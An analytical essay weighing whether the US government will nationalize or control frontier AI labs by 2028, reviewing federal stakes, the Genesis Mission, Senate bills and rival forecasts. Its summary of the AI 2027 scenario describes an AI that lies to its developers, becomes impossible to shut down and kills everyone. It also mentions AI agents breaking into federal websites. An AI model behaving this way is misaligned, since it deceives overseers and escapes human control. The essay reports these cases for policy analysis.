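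Official documents have the opposite bias. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers include almost everything. According to Fortune, Anthropic's prospectus lists both the company's feud with the Pentagon and the end of humanity as risk factors. A risk's appearance on the list is weak evidence of how likely it is.

How the companies spend their money is better evidence than what their heads say. Anthropic is unlikely to have signed a decade of computing contracts if it expected to lose control of its business by 2028. The contracts aren't conclusive evidence, because a lab that didn't sign them would fall behind, and a government that took over might honour them anyway.

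Remarks that go against the speaker's interests also deserve more weight. Amodei's models would be among the first that a regulator blocked, so his support for blocking powers is more informative than Altman's musing about a project he didn't expect to happen. In June Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop deployments, and by the end of November he had suggested that they might block training too. Hassabis moved from the idea of a far-off international laboratory to that of a national testing body that could start soon. Altman has changed least, since the agency he favoured in October is essentially the one he proposed in 2023. In September, after officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, he did call the voluntary process "productive" and say that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advanced (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

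These shifts make a standing federal power over releases more likely, because the companies best placed to fight it in Congress now say they want something like it. The shifts give much less support to the rest of the forecast. An executive may even support regulation because he hopes to prevent a takeover, in which case his enthusiasm for regulation is a sign of how much he dislikes the idea of a takeover.

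Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which of Altman's three paths to support. Choosing the merger would be the first clear sign that a leading lab would agree to give up its independence, though to an international body rather than to Washington.

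## What governments did from 2024 to late 2026

By early December 2026, the US government had not asked Altman or any other lab leader to merge with a rival. Presidents Biden and Trump both left AGI development to private companies. Trump tried to make it easier for these companies to build. From July 2025, his administration also bought shares in companies it considered strategic, but none of them were frontier labs.

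### Relying on private companies

The first official call for an American AGI programme came five months after *Situational Awareness*. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Private companies would still have built the models. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

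This is close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expected, except that the commission didn't say who would decide what to train or release. A journalist who covers AI and geopolitics objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The commission can only advise, and by late 2026 Congress had not set up the programme.

Trump's allies prepared for "AI Manhattan Projects" during the 2024 campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI*. But the draft order that The Washington Post described that July used the phrase for a series of military technology projects. The order also called for a review of regulations, and Trump started with the regulations once he was in office.

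Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 calculations and share the results of their safety tests. This requirement gave officials information but no power to stop a model. Even so, a government preparing to take control of the labs would probably have wanted to keep the requirement.

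In May, as Dubach notes, the administration also scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a few days before companies had to comply with it. The rule would have limited chip exports to most countries and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. When officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, they had to improvise. The rule would have given the government a standing power over model weights, the labs' most valuable asset, though it might not have helped much with Fable, whose users never received its weights.

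The day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank publicly credited him, according to Sandler, but they and their partners were to provide the money. That July the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres that private companies would build and run. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Aschenbrenner had imagined the government bringing researchers to a secure federal site, but at these sites it was offering companies land and easier access to power.

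*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, contained more than 90 measures, most of them meant to help private developers. These included faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and support for open-weight models. Two less noticed measures matter more for the forecast. The Pentagon was to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, and agencies were to write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work.

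Under the emergency agreements, the companies would agree in advance to compelled service. In a war over Taiwan, the Pentagon could then claim chips without first testing the limits of the Defense Production Act in court. The agreements would make rationing easier, but they would also weaken one reason for a takeover, because the armed forces would already have what they needed.

### The Genesis Mission

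Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is the federal programme that looks most like The Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use them to train "scientific foundation models", models specialized for research in fields like nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology. It also directed the department to build AI agents that could plan and run experiments.

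A model that predicts how plasma behaves inside a fusion reactor isn't an attempt at AGI. For general-purpose models, the Department of Energy turned to the existing labs, announcing agreements in December 2025 with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Genesis Mission therefore makes the government a user of frontier models and a developer of narrower ones, while the labs keep all three decisions on which the forecast depends.

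Its budget is also small for a project with that name. In July 2025 Congress had given the department $150 million to prepare its data and begin work on AI models for science. Matching the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year would cost about $128 billion today, more than 800 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the department pays for its supercomputers separately. The department's largest announced machine, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, a fraction of the number the frontier labs use.

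Even so, the Genesis Mission could make a later takeover easier. The national laboratories have guarded sites and thousands of scientists with security clearances, and their staff are now getting used to working with AI companies' models. A president who wanted The Project could house it there. So far, Dubach seems right that the administration adopted Aschenbrenner's rhetoric but not the institutions he proposed.

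### Exports and "national champions"

On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies put together packages of chips, data centres, models and security software, and the government uses loans and diplomacy to help sell them abroad. In February 2026 the administration added a National Champions Initiative, which is meant to bring partner countries' own AI companies into the American packages so that those countries don't have to choose between a local industry and American technology.

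The administration was just as willing to let advanced chips go to the Gulf. Dubach reports that in November 2025 it authorized the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Stargate UAE, a data-centre site under construction in Abu Dhabi, could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE.

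A national-security argument for these exports is that a country that builds on American chips and models is less likely to depend on China's. On this view the United States gains by spreading its technology, whereas on Aschenbrenner's it gains by restricting access to it. Officials could switch from one policy to the other, though every large data centre abroad would make the switch more awkward.

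### From subsidies to shares

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Within weeks the U.S. government was Intel's largest shareholder. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump said he had suggested that Intel give the government a 10 percent stake and that Tan had agreed.

Mancini reports in *Trump Says He 'Would Have Loved' an Nvidia Stake* that the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. Of the $8.9 billion price, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) says the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The administration therefore acquired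 a tenth of Intel without asking Congress for new money.

The purchase was very profitable. The shares were worth as much as $61 billion in 2026, and still about $41 billion after a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump told Fortune magazine in May 2026 that he "should have asked for more".

By then the government had taken many other stakes, but sources don't seem to agree on how many. CBS News cites the Cato Institute's count of 41 companies. Mint's October article counts 43 deals, worth around $30 billion, while Zeballos-Roig, in *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock as a reason*, gives 49 stakes. The totals probably differ because some include warrants (rights to buy shares later) and because some count deals rather than companies. The government doesn't publish a full list of its holdings, according to Fortune's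 *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

Of the 43 deals Mint listed, 14 were in semiconductors, at least 16 were in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and another nine involved quantum computing. These deals look more like an attempt to secure supplies and make money than an attempt to control AI, though a government that wanted control might well begin with chips. Mint quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer", which also suggests that the deals were not preparation for a takeover.

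### Proposals to buy into AI companies

Public shares in the labs themselves became a serious idea in June 2026. Senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with Altman, according to a Reuters columnist's account of a report by the news outlet NOTUS. The companies would have given up the shares voluntarily, and the returns could have paid for public programmes or perhaps for dividends to American households.

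Trump showed interest in the US owning stakes in top AI labs. On 5 June he told reporters, "There are concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and he planned to raise the idea with executives as soon as the following week, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. He also said that he and Bernie Sanders weren't "that far apart" on economics.

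Sanders and Trump were further apart on control. Sanders wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to hold half of each large AI company and give the public a say in how the technology develops. Trump talked about sharing the profits. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that such a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

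In July the press reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. According to Mint, he suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Stan's article covers an interview that Trump gave to TIME on 28 September, published on 1 October. Asked whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, Trump said no. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, an Italian account of the interview, also describes his answer on nationalization as a flat no.

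This is the most direct statement on the forecast by the person who would have to carry out a nationalization. It is good evidence of his policy at the time but weaker evidence of what he would do after a disaster, because he had changed his mind about AI testing within weeks that spring. His reasons may last longer than his answer. According to the transcript TIME (2026) published, he thought that regulation could put companies out of business and that the United States was "winning against the world by a lot". A president who believes this has little reason to take over the companies.

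On 23 November, hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, Trump told CNBC that he "would have loved" a government stake in the company but didn't want an insider-trading case. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint. By 1 December he was pushing for a stake (Charles, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). Bessent had dismissed the idea after the Intel deal, saying that Nvidia didn't need financial support.

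Nvidia would also be far more expensive. Its shares rose 31.5 percent on the day Huang returned, adding about $1 trillion to its value, and fell 5.9 percent the next day. That left the company worth roughly $3.9 trillion, so a stake proportional to the government's stake in Intel would cost about $390 billion. Nvidia has no unpaid grants on that scale for the government to convert into shares, so the government would need either a huge appropriation or a gift. Under a January 2026 licensing rule, the government already collects a share of the proceeds from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China without owning any of the company.

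Trump owned at least $12 million of Nvidia stock, according to the disclosure form that Zeballos-Roig cites, though the White House says independent managers make his investment decisions. A federal purchase that raised the share price would benefit him, which gives the new Democratic majority in Congress a reason to oppose it.

### How much control the shares carry

Some of these holdings come with hardly any power over the company, and one of the smallest comes with a veto.

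| Company | Government's holding | Say over the company's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent | No board seat, and it votes with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel | One "golden share" | Veto over some decisions, such as closing plants |
| Nvidia | None | Nothing formal, but officials helped to restore its chief executive |
| OpenAI, as Altman proposed | 5 percent | Not settled |
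| Large AI companies, under Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Votes and board seats |

The government is Intel's largest shareholder, but when Intel announced the deal, it said the government would have no board representation or special rights to information, and would vote with the board except in limited cases. Those terms are hard to reconcile with Klaassen's description of the administration's stakes as "bids for control".

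The description fits U.S. Steel better. The president received a golden share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop work at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick warned that Trump would use his veto, according to The Wall Street Journal. A golden share in a frontier lab could similarly cover the release of new models. That would give the government standing power over one of the forecast's three decisions, and the forecast would be partly true if this power extended across the industry. But Nippon Steel had to offer something in return for the government's permission to take over a U.S. company, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't currently need such permission to stay in business.

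Sandler argues that even small stakes can give the administration a lot of influence, because it combines them with its other powers. The officials who hold the shares also set tariffs, grant permits and decide on export licences. This is plausible, but it makes the shares themselves look less important, since a company that needs export licences will want to please the president whoever its shareholders are. Trump spoke to Nvidia's board "directly and indirectly" about Huang, and the board changed its mind, although the government owned no Nvidia shares.

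Owning shares could even make the government less willing to control a lab. A 5 percent stake in a lab worth $1.4 trillion would be worth $70 billion. If an order like the Fable 5 suspension cut the share price by a tenth, the public would lose $7 billion on paper, and officials would have to explain the loss. Kalash worries that a state that partly owns an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it or enforce competition law against it, so he wants a separate fund to hold the shares.

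The legal basis for the existing stakes is also doubtful. Sandler found that the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments have no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies. MP Materials, a rare-earths company in which the Pentagon invested $400 million, warned its investors that a court or a later government might undo parts of the deal. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration had built the portfolio without legislation, and he expects the Democratic Congress to investigate it in 2027. If a lab gave its shares away, no one would have to pay for them, but Congress might still have to decide who may hold them.

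### Bills that mention nationalization

At least two Senate proposals have mentioned nationalization. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

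The department would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Officials would only have to study nationalization. A lab would have to submit its model for testing, but the bill contains no provision allowing the government to block a model that does badly. The bill would therefore create compulsory oversight, and officials would have about a year to produce a plan for stronger powers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

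In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which included a similar programme and the reference to nationalization. The draft also deals with child safety and copyright, and would override many state laws on AI. It had not become law either. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again with a Democratic majority.

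These clauses show that senators in both parties are now willing to name nationalization as an option in writing. They are much weaker evidence that a majority would vote for it, because asking a department for options doesn't require anyone to pay for them or fight the companies over them.

### Other governments

Most other countries investing in AI want a domestic industry they don't yet have. India offers its developers public money and access to computing power through the IndiaAI Mission. Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of the country's leading AI companies, in return for this support. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that the public can claim some of the value when public computing power helps create a valuable company. Such a deal would be a commercial bargain with a company that needs help, and is weak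 evidence about whether a government would seize a company that doesn't need it.

Gulf governments often own their AI companies from the start. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, for instance. Gulf investors have also bought shares in American labs, including Humain's stake in xAI and the stake that Abu Dhabi's MGX holds in OpenAI. Foreign states therefore held shares in American frontier labs before the US government did, but they did not take control of what those labs train. The European Union is raising money for large AI computing centres, and Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. Neither has a policy of taking over its AI developers.

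China's government can control companies while owning very little of them. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese company and received one of its three board seats, which gave it more power than the US government got with 9.9 percent of Intel. Officials can also steer labs in which the state owns no shares, for instance through compulsory registration and export controls. But the Chinese state could do most of this before AGI seemed close, so its control isn't an example of rising military stakes forcing a takeover.

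Outside AI, nationalization has been growing. The historian Nicholas Mulder, whose work the Reuters column describes, counts half a trillion dollars of assets that governments have taken over since 2020, the first such surge since the 1970s. Germany, for example, nationalized the gas company Uniper in 2022, after the company lost its Russian supplies and nearly collapsed. Democracies still nationalize companies in peacetime, usually when an important one is about to fail. The leading AI labs, by contrast, were raising record sums in 2026.

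### A scorecard for Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Dubach's review of *Situational Awareness* found that by May 2026 most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure were coming true, while most of its political ones were unfulfilled or had gone into reverse. He calls the political verdict provisional because several deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028. The table updates the political claims to early December 2026 and adds the revenue claim, because Aschenbrenner expected revenue to help make Washington take AGI seriously.

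| Prediction | When | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | About 2026 | Nvidia does from chips; Anthropic's sales are growing very fast but were $16.3 billion in the first half | Partly met |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre | 2026/27 | Officials test models and threaten careless labs, but the president is optimistic | Partly met |
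| The leading labs merge | By 2027/28 | They remain rivals | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By 2027/28 | It has approved nothing on this scale | Not yet due |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | By 2027/28 | They work at their own companies | Not yet due |
| A government-led AGI project is under way | 2027/28 | The Genesis Mission trains scientific models | Not yet due |
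| Washington tightens export controls as the stakes become clear | No firm date | It has loosened them for China and the Gulf | Not met |

Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction is hard to judge. Nvidia's data-centre business passed $100 billion in the year to January 2025, but it was already close to that rate when he wrote, so counting it would make the prediction too easy. He was thinking mainly of companies like Microsoft or Google selling AI products. They bundle much of what they sell with other software, so their AI revenue is difficult to separate. The growth he predicted has happened, and Anthropic's first-half figure understates its sales by the end of the year.

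Whether the forecast was right about the mood in Washington depends on how it is read. In the forecast, frightened officials ask each other whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By the autumn there was some fear. The government had set up voluntary testing, obtained the Accord and created the Super Intelligence Force. Trump told TIME that companies whose agents broke into federal websites could face penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them". But in the same interview he said that the Justice Department and the FBI were all the guardrail he needed, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

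Trump softened his position a little in November. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told *60 Minutes* he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as they didn't leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Officials had come to think AI needed watching, but few of them talked as though they needed to build it themselves. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

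The four predictions that aren't due yet all describe parts of The Project, so they will probably all come true or all fail. Counting them as four separate failures would judge the forecast too harshly. But the events they describe would take time. A merger could take months to negotiate even if the labs wanted one, and a secure site for a few hundred researchers would need buildings, clearances and chips.

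The federal budget offers few regular chances to fund a large AGI programme before Aschenbrenner's window closes. The president's next budget request is due in February 2027, for the financial year that begins that October. If it doesn't include such a programme, money from the following year's request would normally become available in October 2028, three months before the window closes. Congress can approve money much faster in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic, so a late start would probably require an emergency.

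## Rival forecasts of how labs and the state will end up

Even if Aschenbrenner's Project doesn't appear by the end of 2028, the labs could still end up much closer to the government than they are now. Other writers have described several arrangements, from labs regulated like airlines to a joint programme with America's allies. Some predict these arrangements, some propose them, and some do both in the same paper.

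### Control that grows lever by lever

The 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner that introduced the term "soft nationalization" predicts that officials will tighten their control of the labs as they worry more about national security. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe.

| What the government influences | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring key data | Permanent officials inside the lab |
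| Management | Advisers to the lab's leaders | Government appoints executives |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | Labs become part of a federal agency |
| Development | Labs report large training runs | A ban on runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Labs disclose their main customers | A government agency is the only distributor |
| Uses | Labs report misuse | Government decides every use |
| Computing power | Companies report what they have | Government owns the main clusters |
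| Staff | Security clearances | Government employs or conscripts key researchers |
| Research | Limits on sharing some findings | Government owns the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Labs report break-ins | Compulsory practices, tested by government hackers |
| Containment | Labs test models in isolation | Officials can switch a system off |
| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | A full buyout |
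| Profits | Rules against shifting profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

The reply illustrates the levers with three invented scenarios. In the mildest, set in early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, and stations liaisons at the labs. In the second, set in late 2029, news of Chinese drone swarms leads the government to require security clearances, take board seats and issue permits for advanced chips. It buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, when it acquires a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses. The scenarios aren't meant as predictions, but if events followed them, the labs would still be making their own main decisions at the end of 2028.

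By December 2026 officials had used mild levers from several of these sets, including contracts and voluntary testing. They had also briefly used a severe one, cutting off Fable 5's foreign customers. But the Trump administration had dropped the requirement to report large training runs and the planned licences for exporting model weights. These reversals fit poorly with a model in which control steadily grows, although its defenders could say that officials weren't yet worried enough.

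That defence makes the forecast hard to refute. If a few contracts count as soft nationalization, the forecast has already come true. If nationalization only has to happen once officials are worried enough, no missed deadline can prove the forecast wrong. A fairer version would predict that by 2028 officials will have standing power over decisions about at least one of training, access and release.

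Someone who takes superintelligence very seriously might object that frightened officials would skip lesser measures, find a way around the cost and legal problems, and go straight to total nationalization or its equivalent. The best reply is that politicians usually need years to become that frightened. In the meantime they would try lesser measures, and how well those worked would affect whether they went further. This reply is convincing if AI improves gradually. If AI went from useful to far beyond human level within a few months, officials would have little time to try anything else first.

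### Escalation in stages

The Cairo Review puts similar measures in an order:

1. Officials gain visibility, through compulsory reporting, model testing and security requirements.
2. They make some activities conditional on their permission, such as releasing weights or deploying a model with dangerous cyber abilities.
3. They integrate the labs into government work, with classified development, secure sites and priority access to chips and power.

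Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint officials or a crisis occurs. Four triggers could push the United States to the third stage or beyond: an alarming new capability, a loss of visibility, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Loss of visibility means officials learn too late about a big training run or a jump in what a model can do. This has probably become more likely since 2025, because without the reporting requirement officials depend on labs to volunteer the information. The labs disclosed their encryption discoveries in 2026, but a lab worried about losing its lead might not.

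According to the essay, the most likely result is an arrangement like the defence industry's. Investors would still own the labs, but the labs would have classified projects and security clearances, and the government would get priority in a crisis. The essay predicts that the pressures towards this arrangement will converge in the late 2020s. If officials also gained lasting power over releases by the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner's forecast would be partly true.

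But the stages haven't come in order so far. Government agencies have used Claude since 2024, including on classified systems, and The Cairo Review says that Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA. Both belong to the third stage. In December 2026, though, officials were still considering compulsory incident reports, which belong to the first. If the stages can happen in any order, a lab's deep involvement in classified work doesn't mean that seizure is next.

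The essay also suggests that cloud companies could become unofficial regulators, as Amazon arguably did when it reportedly warned officials about Fable 5. Officials could then stop a release by pressuring the company that hosts the model, which might be hard for outsiders to notice. But such interventions make Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers, which gives officials a reason to stop well short of a takeover.

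### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors about the company OpenBrain, for most of the story the government doesn't own the labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes officials drawing the companies into a relationship more like that of a defence contractor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for accuracy and weren't recommending anything.

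In *AI 2027*, AI is doing most of the research at OpenBrain by August 2027, and the White House orders the company to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees. Officials also plan to use the Defense Production Act if the American lead is threatened. They would take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. *AI 2027* admits in a note that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the rivals' chief executives resisted, though they might be bought off. The Act lets the government allocate scarce supplies, but it was not written to transfer one company's data centres to a competitor.

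The story splits after OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them. Company leaders and senior defence officials decide together whether to carry on.

- In the race ending they carry on, and the government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers. Officials come to rely on it so heavily that they are very unlikely to shut it down. It eventually kills everyone.
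- In the slowdown ending the United States combines its leading AI projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. They build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials, who use their power fairly well.

The slowdown ending resembles The Project because the leading projects merge and pool their computing power. The main difference is that company leaders share control with the government. By the test used here, Aschenbrenner's forecast would be true only if the officials on the committee had the final say. The race ending is harder to classify because the officials may keep their legal powers while the AI makes the decisions that matter. Neither ending depends on the government buying OpenBrain.

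Kokotajlo and his team published a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. He told Lawfare that it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that it assumes the government follows the team's advice. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and share everything except their model weights, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

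Under the plan, the labs would stay separate, but governments would limit what they can train. If this happened by 2028, Aschenbrenner's forecast would be partly true. However, the plan is not evidence that Kokotajlo now expects governments to behave this way.

### A central project, American or allied

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the US government is likely to pursue a national project similar to The Project. They oppose it as too dangerous. They don't give a date, and the project they describe needn't involve nationalization.

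This agreement with Aschenbrenner supports his forecast less than an independent analysis would, because Barnett and Scher base the scenario partly on his work and share his premise that governments will step in once AI matters enough militarily. They don't offer separate evidence that officials will act in time.

They propose an international halt to frontier AI development, which could last for decades. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor large computing clusters and stop dangerous training. A government with that power would control one of the three decisions, so Aschenbrenner's forecast could come partly true because officials wanted to prevent superintelligence. In another scenario they describe, rival countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The labs could remain private, but threats from foreign governments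 would limit what the labs dared to build.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes ways to make a central project safer, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. In its proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, particularly about training new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The paper also notes that people dispute whether the president could use the Defense Production Act to create such a project, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

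A central project could also include other countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads, Lockheed Martin runs as the main contractor, and allies help to pay for. The AI version would have five phases:

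1. The partners agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model.
3. If that goes well, they invest in bigger clusters.
4. They bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership.
5. They negotiate agreements with adversaries.

The fourth phase would give the partnership a monopoly on the computing power needed for frontier models. Belfield expects the US government would make the main decisions and consult its partners. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then be true even though no company had been nationalized. But Belfield says building such institutions could take years or decades, so a pilot is probably the most that could exist by 2028.

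He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility, where private projects come first. He predicts that nationalization or a fully state-run Manhattan Project is very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of experience. He thinks a public-private partnership is more likely.

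One of his reasons for expecting a partnership has since weakened. He thought clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would strain even the largest companies and make sharing the cost attractive. But in 2026 the largest technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions together. Another of his reasons, that an American project would need supplies from allies, still holds.

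The government will also have some computing power of its own. Besides Solstice, companies are helping to build other AI supercomputers for the national laboratories, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Discovery is due at Oak Ridge in 2028, and Mission, due at Los Alamos in 2027, will run classified simulations of nuclear weapons. A central project could start on these machines, but it would soon need the frontier labs' chips too.

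### Labs that remain ordinary private companies

The labs could also stay private under federal rules, as airlines do. OpenAI proposed such an arrangement in June 2026, the day after Trump's order on AI testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint would turn the main features of state laws in California, New York and Illinois into a federal law that overrides state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would become the main evaluator of frontier models and would measure how far AI was improving itself. The government would also prepare society for AI risks, for instance by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

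The company proposing this would benefit from it, but it could plausibly happen. The labs would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and officials might learn enough from testing to feel no need for more control. In that case, the labs would be making all three decisions themselves by 2028, and Aschenbrenner's forecast would be false.

Regulation can still grow into stronger government control. Belfield describes a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then have to submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before they start. Similarly, a requirement that companies share test results could become a government power to block a release. Each step has precedents in other industries, such as nuclear power. Yet by the end officials could stop both training and release, which is more control than some versions of soft nationalization involve.

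Barnett and Scher consider lightly regulated private development untenable. It was still in place in December 2026, 19 months after they wrote this, despite break-ins by AI agents and discoveries that affected encryption. That is some evidence that it is sturdier than they thought, but they didn't say how long it would last, and they were mainly worried about much more capable systems.

The government could also hold an informal veto over labs that still looked private. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos any further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials were apparently worried that the wrong people would gain access to Mythos's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. If labs made a habit of agreeing to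 such requests, the government would have something close to a veto.

### Labs that steer the state

A lab could instead become so useful or powerful that officials do what it wants, as in part of *AI 2027*. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors call for regulations to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has enough support from the president to prevent them. *AI 2027* also warns that a person or small group controlling superintelligence could seize total power and no longer need the public or their former allies.

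*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a related possibility in which private companies stay largely in charge of AI development while the United States uses their AI to gain a decisive military lead and force other countries to accept its terms. The government would still be involved, but company leaders would have much more say than in a national project.

Company leaders have already influenced AI policy, most clearly when their phone calls to Trump led him to weaken his testing order. But weakening a rule is far easier than running a government, and a lab that could steer the government could presumably have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 a few weeks later.

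This outcome could easily be mistaken for state control. Suppose officials could legally veto any release but used that power only against the competitors of one favoured lab. The government would be in charge on paper, but the favoured lab would get whatever it wanted. Observers could tell the difference only by seeing whether officials ever blocked something that lab badly wanted to do.

### How the definition changes the probability

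Belfield calls nationalization very unlikely, while Barnett and Scher call a US national project likely. These forecasts are compatible, because a public-private partnership would count as a national project but not as nationalization. Definitions also matter for numerical forecasts. Prediction websites such as Metaculus and Manifold settle each question by its written criteria, so a percentage is hard to interpret without them.

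The table uses invented probabilities to show how large the effect can be. Each column on the right is for a different question about the end of 2028.

| How things stand at the end of 2028 | Invented chance | Does the government own most of a leading lab? | Do officials make all three decisions for the leading labs? | Do officials have standing power over at least one decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
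| Total nationalization | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central project run through contracts | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soft nationalization, with a veto over releases | 30% | No | No | Yes |
| Private firms under ordinary regulation | 50% | No | No | No |
| Labs that steer the state | 5% | No | No | No |
| Chance that the answer is yes | | 5% | 15% | 45% |

The same person, with the same beliefs, would answer 5, 15 or 45 percent depending on the question. Asking whether the government owned any shares in a lab could be even more misleading. If labs gave the government small non-voting stakes in half of the scenarios with ordinary regulation, the chance of a yes would be at least 30 percent, but the government would control nothing in most of the yes cases.

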